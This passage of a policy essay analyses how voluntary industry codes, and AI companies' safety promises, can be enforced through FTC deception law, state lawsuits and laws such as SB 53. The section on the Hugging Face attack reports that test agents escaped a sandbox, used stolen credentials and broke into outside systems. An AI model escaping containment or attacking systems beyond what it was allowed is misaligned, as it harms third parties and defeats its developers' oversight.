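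All of this assumes that a lax reading counts as a breach, and under an open term it often doesn't. In 2015 the NAI told members to make a "reasonable analysis" of which health conditions were sensitive. When staff thought that a few members' health audiences were close to being sensitive, they could only urge those members to reconsider. Another member had published a list of health audiences that would have required consent, which it had not obtained. It attested that it did not use the information for targeted advertising, and staff found no breach. The accountability programme can establish a breach more easily, because anybody can see whether a link is on a page.

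Members can also change a rule instead of obeying it. A company with its own safety framework can do this alone, as Anthropic did with most of its promise to pause, and conduct that would have broken the old rule is then no longer a breach.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a reasonable case for restraint. They argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate only when it fails, because most firms will cooperate and punishment makes them defensive. The NAI similarly argued that members are more open about their shortcomings when they do not expect punishment. But Ayres and Braithwaite thought that persuasion worked best when everyone knew that a severe penalty could follow. An association that never uses its severe penalties gives members little reason to expect them, and the AI codes have no severe penalties.

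### What codes without sanctions achieved

The best-known test of such a code comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A few years later the American chemical makers' association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme for improving their environmental and safety practices. The programme had no outside inspectors at first, and the association did not penalise members that fell short.

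Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions figures that American plants must report to the government, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type. Members did not improve faster than other firms, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Dirtier firms were also more likely to belong, much as untrustworthy websites were more likely to carry TRUSTe's seal.

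King and Lenox could not show that sanctions would have changed the result, because every member was under the same rules. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes and concluded that a programme can avoid attracting the worst firms if it has explicit sanctions. This conclusion is tentative because they compared only four programmes.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution from members' plants by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate paper, they found that members' plants had fewer accidents. Members may have worked hardest on the failures that outsiders would notice, since an explosion is more likely than a slow leak to make the news. The association now requires outside certification.

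Privacy codes have a longer record of disappearing. Gellman and Dixon (2011), in *Many Failures*, reviewed the main American privacy schemes of 1997 to 2007 for the World Privacy Forum and concluded that most had failed in some important way and that many had vanished. A group of companies that sold information for identifying and locating people formed in 1997 and closed in 2001, citing a new law that did not cover them. The Privacy Leadership Initiative lasted about two years. The Online Privacy Alliance did nothing substantial after 2001, though its website appeared to have been updated in 2011, when Congress and the FTC were again taking an interest. The NAI revived in 2008 in similar circumstances.

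Enforcement weakened as membership fell. TRUSTe handled complaints about the NAI's members in those years, and Dixon traced how its public reports shrank. In March 2002 TRUSTe reported 30 complaints about the NAI's opt-out. By the end of 2004 it reported only the issues it had resolved, then only a total, and from late 2006 it published nothing specific to the NAI.

Gellman and Dixon are privacy advocates, and they count any scheme that disappears as a failure, which is a harsh test for a group set up for a limited purpose. They left out TRUSTe, which survived. They attribute the collapse mainly to the loss of political pressure, but the internet advertising market crashed in the same years and put many companies out of business. The crash could explain some of the NAI's lost members, but it explains the revivals less well, since they came soon after the FTC renewed its interest.

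The NAI's own reports are more positive. By 2015 the NAI had grown from two members to 101, and its staff found that members were "overwhelmingly" meeting the code. Those findings are most reliable where staff ran their own tests, as they did on opt-outs. On data security, staff relied on written assurances and carried out no audits. The NAI stopped enforcing its code in 2023, as states were passing privacy laws, which does not fit the World Privacy Forum's pattern of enforcement ending as the threat of law recedes.

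### Reputation as a punishment

Defenders of voluntary codes reply that formal sanctions matter less than they seem to, because customers, investors and staff punish a company that breaks its word. This pressure sometimes works quickly. OpenAI dropped the harsh terms in its exit agreements within days of journalists exposing them. Anyone could see what was wrong with the terms, and current and former staff were among the people most offended.

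Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a harder case. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for significant new public releases, and in Seoul it promised to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report. A Google executive, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental" and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google had meanwhile opened the model to people who used its chatbot for free.

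Neither promise defined "release", so Google could use this defence, although it stretched the word a long way. Google published a six-page report on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Critics called it thin, and a fuller version followed. In June protesters staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to rule on whether it was.

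Customers showed no sign of punishing Google, which reported that its Gemini app had 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and more than 650 million by October. Most users had probably never heard of the dispute, and those who had could not tell from a late report whether the model was less safe.

Google did change its practice, publishing safety documentation on the day of release for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August and Gemini 3 Pro in November. The criticism probably helped, since outsiders can easily spot a missing document and a company can supply one with little effort. But Google may also have been preparing for a California law, passed in September, that would require large developers to publish such reports when they release a new frontier model, starting in January 2026.

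## Enforcing voluntary promises through consumer protection law

Courts and consumer protection agencies can decide whether a company has told the public something false, even though nobody could rule on Google's Seoul commitments. Deception law forbids misleading claims, including those a company was free not to make. If a firm tells customers that it follows a voluntary code, a regulator can treat that statement like any other advertising claim.

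The FTC enforces the main federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception under its 1983 policy statement, it has to show that a company made a claim, that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. A claim can be words, pictures or a misleading omission. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. Most states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce.

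The regulator enforces a member's public claim to follow the code rather than the code itself. If two members break the same rule in the same way, but only one advertised that it follows the code, only that one has clearly made a false claim.

### Three promises put to the test

| Promise | Is the claim definite? | Would it mislead a reasonable person? | Would it matter to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
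| "We follow the NAI code" | As definite as the rule the firm broke | Yes, if people assume that members keep the rules | The FTC presumes so, because the claim is express |
| "We test every model for biological risk before release" | Yes, apart from "test" and "release" | Yes, if the firm skipped a model; arguably, if the test was feeble | The FTC presumes so, but the firm could dispute it |
| "We maintain robust controls" | Barely | Only if something else gives the words a meaning | Hard to show |

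The meaning of a promise to follow the NAI code depends on the code's text. The 2020 code named cancer, so a member that targeted people it had inferred to have cancer, without their consent, would have made its promise false. Under the Framework that replaced it, the same conduct makes the promise false only where a law required consent, and a regulator could then usually enforce that law directly. Few people know what either document contains, but the commission would answer that a reasonable person takes the promise to mean that the firm keeps the rules, whatever they are.

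The promise about biological testing is much easier to disprove, because "every" means that one untested model breaks it. A company that asked its model ten quiz questions could still claim to have tested it. The commission could reply that a reasonable reader expects a test capable of finding the danger, and that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The meaning of "release" is also open to dispute, as Google showed when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental.

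Materiality may be the biggest obstacle for AI promises of this kind. Somebody who uses a chatbot to write e-mails probably didn't choose it because of its biology tests, though a hospital or government department buying the same model might care much more about them. The commission presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, but a company can try to rebut the presumption.

A promise of "robust controls" is close to what lawyers call puffery, a boast too vague for anybody to rely on, like "the best coffee in town". No particular fact would show it to be false. A claim that uses a term with a settled technical meaning can be checked against the facts. In 2020 the FTC charged the video-call company Zoom over its claim to offer "end-to-end" encryption, which engineers agree means that only the people on a call can decrypt it. Zoom held keys that could unlock its customers' meetings.

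### When the overall impression rescues a vague claim

The commission judges a claim by the impression the whole message leaves. In a 2009 case, the retailer Sears had paid customers $10 to install software that its invitation said would track their "online browsing". The software also recorded bank statements, prescription records and the contents of shopping baskets. Sears described this in a long licence agreement, but the commission alleged that a disclosure buried so deep did not correct the impression the invitation gave.

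The same reasoning can give meaning to a vague word. Suppose an AI company puts "robust controls" beside a diagram of a sealed testing environment and a sentence about engineers who watch every test. A reasonable reader would conclude that a model could not easily get out, and that somebody would notice if it did. Similarly, the FTC has for two decades treated promises of "reasonable" or "appropriate" data security as claims that a company could break, usually pointing to basic failures such as easily guessed passwords. Experts may disagree about how much security is reasonable and still agree that some practices are not reasonable in any sensible sense of the word.

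Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), described this as a move from enforcing broken promises to enforcing broken expectations. They found that nearly all of the commission's privacy cases had ended in settlements. Courts have therefore said little about how far the argument extends, and a company with good lawyers might get a better result in court than most have got by settling.

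Vague wording helps a company defend itself in public. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI therefore benefited from its own unclear drafting. Under deception law, however, if reasonable consumers can read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one.

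### Google and the Safari cookies

The best example of a regulator enforcing a voluntary code is the FTC's 2012 case against Google. Apple's Safari browser blocked most cookies from advertising networks by default. Google told Safari users that this setting "effectively accomplishes the same thing" as opting out of its advertising cookie. According to the FTC (2012), Google placed the cookie anyway for several months in 2011 and 2012.

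Safari made an exception that let a site set a cookie when a visitor submitted a form. The FTC (2012) explained that Google used code that falsely signaled to the browser that the visitor was submitting a form. Safari then accepted a temporary cookie from Google's DoubleClick advertising network, and after that every other cookie from that network.

The commission also used the NAI code against Google. Google had told the public that it belonged to the NAI, whose code required members to disclose how they collected and used data. The commission alleged that Google had not made these disclosures. Its case relied on a plain duty to tell people the truth, not on the code's vague terms.

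Google paid $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the commission had obtained for a breach of one of its orders. The commission could demand the money only because Google was already under an order, which came from an October 2011 settlement of charges over the launch of its social network, Buzz. That settlement followed a complaint by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC's *FTC Fines Google $22.5 Million for Privacy Violations* (2012) notes that it required independent privacy audits for 20 years. It also barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices, including its compliance with outside privacy programmes. JD Supra explains that the allegation about the NAI code rested on this earlier commitment. The 2011 order therefore exposed Google, though not other companies, to financial penalties for any false claim to follow a privacy code.

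The result is less decisive than the size of the penalty suggests. The $22.5 million equaled roughly five hours of Google's 2011 revenue of about $38 billion. Google admitted nothing in the settlement, which led Thomas Rosch, one of the five commissioners, to vote against it. No court ruled on whether Google had broken the NAI code.

### False badges and skipped checks

Most of the other code cases concern claims that anybody could check. In 2008, Connolly found 206 firms falsely claiming membership of the Safe Harbor. The FTC brought its first cases over such claims the following year. In January 2014 it settled with twelve more companies, including three American football teams, which had all let their yearly certification lapse but kept advertising it. The commission noted that a lapsed certificate did not necessarily mean a firm had mishandled anyone's data.

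Cases over lapsed certificates take little work to bring, since the regulator needs only the firm's website and a dated list of certifications. A firm that renewed its certificate every year but interpreted the privacy principles as loosely as it could was at much less risk of enforcement.

The commission applied the same approach to TRUSTe, whose seal Edelman had found on a disproportionate number of untrustworthy websites. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but in November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and early 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It agreed to pay $200,000, which comes to less than $200 for each missed check.

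The case did not address the main complaint about the seal, which was that visitors took "trust" to mean far more than members had promised. The commission could have argued that the seal gave a misleading overall impression, and Edelman's figures would have been useful evidence. Instead, it pursued the promise whose breaches it could count. Deception law tends to enforce the precise parts of a code, which often concern paperwork.

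### Why a first deception often brings an order

When the FTC finds a first deception, it can usually order the company to stop but cannot fine it. Zoom, for example, paid nothing in its settlement. The FTC can seek civil penalties mainly when a company breaks an existing order or one of the commission's detailed rules. An order typically lasts 20 years, and each breach can now cost more than $50,000. In the largest example, Facebook settled privacy charges in 2012 without a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

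The reason for this apparent leniency is that "unfair or deceptive" is open to interpretation, and a company may not know in advance how the commission will read it. The order spells out what the law requires of that company, which then has little excuse for later violations. The order must therefore be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down an order against LabMD, a small medical laboratory, because the order required "reasonable" data security without specifying what the laboratory had to do.

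For about forty years the commission also asked courts to make companies give back money they had gained by deception. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the statute the commission relied on did not allow this. The commission can still seek refunds by another route, but it is slower and narrower. A company that makes a false safety promise for the first time may therefore face no federal financial penalty, although it must comply with an order for the next two decades.

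### The federal investigation of AI companies

The commission confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the investigation had been under way for months and that the commission had not said whether it had found any violation. Two weeks later, the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

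Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The commission wants records of safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Asking for both makes sense in a deception case, because a regulator has to compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew.

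The commission could also argue that the companies acted unfairly, which doesn't require proof of a false statement. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, seemed as concerned with harm as with honesty when he suggested that developers should be liable for damage from hacking tests that they told their agents to run.

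### The attack on Hugging Face

California moved faster than the commission. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face.

During OpenAI's tests, agents powered by experimental versions of its models got out of a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a coordinated attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the number at about 700. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

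OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. The state adds that OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it builds into its public models. There is an ordinary reason to do that, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But containment then depends entirely on the sandbox and the people watching it.

The state also says that an agent got into Australian government systems in June, including a health statistics portal, and that agents have broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that the figure counts losses of control that the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

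### Which of OpenAI's promises California calls false

California alleges that several of OpenAI's assurances misled its customers and the public. The table lists each assurance, in the state's words rather than OpenAI's, next to the relevant facts.

| What OpenAI assured the public, according to the state | What happened | How definite the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| Its experimental testing took place under "strict control" | Agents left the test environment | Elastic, like "robust" |
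| The testing had "constant oversight" | OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack | Definite, since one long gap disproves it |
| Its safeguards included "robust monitoring" | Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did | Elastic, but there is evidence of what OpenAI's own staff expected |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models breaking out and doing damage | Models broke out and did damage | Definite, unless OpenAI promised only to try |

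The phrase "constant oversight" probably helps the state's case most, because no dispute about the science of monitoring can explain how a company that was watching constantly missed a two-day attack. Much will depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's publications and on whether they described all of its testing or only some.

The state can also use OpenAI's own standards to give "robust monitoring" a meaning. It alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the attack OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. Even if a court has no general definition of robust monitoring, it can find that a company misled people by calling its monitoring robust when its own experts thought something important was missing.

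Other states have challenged a broader word, "safe". Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over the marketing of ChatGPT as safe. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarizes the allegations, which include dangerous medical advice and instructions given to children who were considering suicide. Eight more states brought their own consumer protection case in October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Because "safe" is very vague, these cases depend heavily on the overall impression. But the people allegedly harmed were the product's users or their families, and the promise was addressed to them. In the Hugging Face case, the victim was another company, which had not relied on OpenAI's assurances when the agents attacked it.

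### What California is asking for

The complaint's caption cites two California statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisances, but not the state's newer frontier AI law, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks. The plaintiff could still rely on the frontier AI law indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, which lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other statutes.

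The state's fraud theory works much like federal deception law. The state has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but it doesn't have to show that any customer lost money. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers a considerable number of people, and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California's courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint while knowing the danger, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids.

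Bonta is asking a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it return money and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Unlike the FTC, California can seek penalties for a first deception.

The total depends on what counts as one violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted a million Californians who had received a misleading assurance, they would total $2.5 billion for each defendant. There is precedent for a large count. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations.

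The information the lawsuit uncovers may matter as much as the money it costs OpenAI. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that a judge could order better monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before a trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Bonta's office says it needs that account, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Most consumer cases settle, however, and a settlement before trial could keep much of the remaining evidence private.

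OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Spokesman Drew Pusateri complained that the state was singling out one company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. He pointed to the technical report OpenAI published, the independent report it commissioned and the safeguards it has since strengthened, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. This may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was no worse than the industry's, but it does not answer the deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI told the public about its own testing. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

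### Making a promise binding by agreement

California already had an agreement with OpenAI when the attack happened. In 2025 the company wanted to restructure into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charitable assets, could have gone to court to stop it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the plan after OpenAI signed the agreement with his office. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes the agreement as binding and says it required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

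The committee sits at the level of the foundation's board. It can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow one. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite by itself. Unlike most voluntary codes, OpenAI's promise was made in exchange for something, the state's consent, and a named public official can sue if OpenAI breaks it.

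The agreement specifies who decides, but not the level of risk at which they must act. Its strongest remedy is to halt a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in a test. Neither of California's two claims is for breach of the agreement, most likely because a company can have the required committee, hold the required reviews and still lose control of its agents. Attorneys general rarely have this much leverage. OpenAI needed their consent because it began as a charity, unlike Google and Meta.

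### Is the White House Accord enforceable?

NPR calls the Accord nonbinding, although Semafor describes its deadlines as binding. A government could apply political pressure without a legal claim, but it would need one to enforce the Accord.

The Accord would be difficult to enforce as a contract. A court would look for signs that the companies made their promises in return for something and that both sides meant to be legally bound. The government did not promise the companies anything definite in the text, most of which describes what companies "should" do.

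Deception law offers a more promising route, because it requires neither an exchange nor an intention to be bound. Six companies told the public that they were "committed" to the Accord's controls and audits. A regulator could argue that customers would reasonably take this to describe how the companies work. The companies could reply that they made the promise at the White House, not in an advert, and that much of it concerns the future. A promise made sincerely and later broken was not necessarily false when it was made. Words such as "robust" and "empower" would also raise the difficulties described above.

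A company can lose some of these defences by repeating the promise. If it writes on a page for business customers that it complies with the Accord, that is an advertising claim about the present, like Google's statement about the NAI. The December timetable also created promises that are easy to check. A company that falsely announced it had hired an external auditor would be making the kind of claim the commission has pursued since the Safe Harbor cases. It would be much harder to catch a company that hired an auditor but gave it almost nothing to examine.

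It is uncertain whether anybody would bring the case. Ferguson belongs to the White House's AI task force, whose working group oversees the Accord, so he may know early when a company falls short, but he might be reluctant to sue over an agreement that the president has celebrated. State attorneys general do not have this conflict. Myrow reports that 15 states besides California have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack.

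### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

If the law punishes false statements, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to make fewer and vaguer promises. Suppose an exact safety promise brings in $10 million a year in extra business and a vague one brings in $7 million. Each year there is an 8% chance of a lapse that would break the exact promise and cost the company $50 million in legal fees, payments and lost customers. The exact promise is then worth 10 − 0.08 × 50 = $6 million a year. If nobody can sue over the vague promise, it is worth the full $7 million, so the company does better with it. The exact promise is worth more only if the annual chance of a lapse is below 6%.

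A company can also withdraw a promise. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI*, published by Scientific American, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks a court to make OpenAI restore an earlier commitment to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research. Deception law gives little help in such cases, because a company that openly drops a promise no longer makes the claim. One exception is data the company collected before it dropped the promise. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, the seller of *Hooked on Phonics*, which had promised not to share customers' data and then rewrote its policy and rented the data out. The commission said it was unfair to apply the new policy to people who had provided their data under the old one. By the same logic, an AI company might be free to weaken its promises about future chats but not about the ones it already holds.

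It is hard to tell how much fear of liability has shaped AI codes. xAI changed firm commitments into things it "may" do, and Google DeepMind removed numbers from its thresholds, but neither change is known to have followed legal advice. The number of Seoul frameworks also grew even though the FTC's power to punish deception was well known. Companies also have reasons to be exact, particularly when their customers ask for details.

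The incentive to be vague also weakens if regulators can win cases against vague promises. If a regulator relying on the overall impression would succeed half the time against the same company, the vague promise is now worth 7 − 0.08 × 0.5 × 50 = $5 million a year, and the exact one, at $6 million, is the better choice. Cases about broken expectations therefore punish the firms involved and also reduce what other firms can gain by choosing a looser word.

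Claims that do not depend on a promise have a similar effect. If California wins on public nuisance, a company whose agents attack a stranger's computers could be liable whether it had published a detailed safety policy or none. Publishing less would then protect it from only part of its potential liability.

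## Laws that make companies keep their own codes

A company that fears liability for an exact promise can make a vague one, or none. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so they can no longer promise nothing. The law leaves the safety standards to each company, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own.

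John Braithwaite called this approach "enforced self-regulation" in 1982, and he and Ian Ayres developed it in *Responsive Regulation*. Under their proposal, each company drafts rules to suit its own circumstances, and a regulator approves the draft or sends it back as too weak. Breaking the approved rules is then illegal. SB 53 also has companies draft their own rules and lets the state punish violations, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the draft.

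### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) places its full duties on any "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Companies that meet the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report on each new model.

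A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks from models that only its own staff use. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

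SB 53 goes beyond disclosure because it requires companies to "comply with" their own frameworks. A company that fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Several companies that signed the Seoul commitments never published a framework. In California, a large developer now risks a penalty for failing to publish one.

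The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. This should help the attorney general where deception law is weak, because the state probably won't have to show that a statement about biology tests affected what anybody bought. But the law excuses statements a company made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances, whereas the FTC does not have to prove intent.

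Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that it would formalize practices that many leading developers already followed and make them publicly accountable for their commitments. Legislators had weakened the bill considerably. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so the deterrent depends heavily on how many violations a court would count.

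### Defined terms and open terms in SB 53

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

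California's definition covers more than some companies had chosen to cover. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A danger that might kill 500 people falls below that scale but well within California's definition.

| Term in SB 53 | Who settles its meaning |
|---|---|
| Frontier model | The statute: more than 10²⁶ operations |
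| Catastrophic risk | The statute, although a court may have to decide what is "foreseeable" and "material" |
| Threshold for a dangerous capability | The company |
| Adequate safeguards | The company |
| Model "substantially modified" enough to need a new report | The company, which must explain its method |
| Material modification of a framework | Nobody, until a court rules |

The law lets each company decide how capable a model must be before safeguards apply. An earlier draft defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators merged that definition into "catastrophic risk". According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. On that reading, a company could satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it rarely uses them.

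Voluntary codes lack an interpreter, and courts could gradually take on that role. If the attorney general sued over a promise of "robust" monitoring, a judge would have to decide what the company had committed to do. But the ruling would concern only that company's document, and a rival could have used the same word in a different context. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

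The definitions also determine what a company must report. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, because legislators narrowed several categories to cases of actual harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also trigger the duty, but only if it does so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the best-known loss of control so far, apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it.

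### One framework for the law, another for everything else

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the new laws by writing documents separate from their existing safety policies. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. OpenAI has also kept its Preparedness Framework, which it says includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

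There is a reasonable case for separating ambitions from legal duties, because a company's lawyers would probably remove the ambitions if every one became a legal duty. But the separation may also leave the best-known promises outside the law. For example, OpenAI's instruction to halt development when a model reaches a Critical threshold is in its Preparedness Framework.

The attorney general could dispute this. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, not its title, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks", which is close to the statutory definition. The companies would answer that the law requires one framework and that they have said which document it is. No court has considered the question. Even if the companies are right, the ban on misleading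 statements about managing catastrophic risk covers what they say about their voluntary policies.

### New York's regulator and California's auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes the same approach. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after legislators brought it closer to California's law.

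Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the state's RAISE Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's law has no equivalent. If the office explained in its rules what a threshold must contain, companies would have less freedom to leave the term vague. But it could also limit its rules to forms and deadlines.

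In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws that regulate AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that companies don't need an audit to do business in the state, although having one may reduce their liability for harm. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* wrongly suggests that audits are now mandatory.

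From January 2029, anyone who audits AI controls for compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, take on a client when a financial interest would impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past year. The White House Accord has no such independence rules. A second, voluntary tier gives some organisations a government credential. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of stationing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies.

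An auditor who checks compliance with SB 53 will still mostly check whether a company follows its own framework, because that is what the statute requires. The registration rules can make the auditor more honest, but they don't make the framework stricter.

Federal law may supersede these state laws. In early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI but had passed none. Earlier proposals drew on the state laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, a blueprint that OpenAI published in June would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that same week. If Congress copies the state laws, companies across the country will still write their own thresholds. Changing that would require a regulator with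 the power to reject a threshold.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts more direct duties on developers. All providers of general-purpose AI models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure their models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

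The code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to meet these duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. Companies that decline to sign must still meet the duties and show that they comply by some other adequate means. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

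*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) mentions about 180 organisations, but they signed a different code, on labelling AI-made content.

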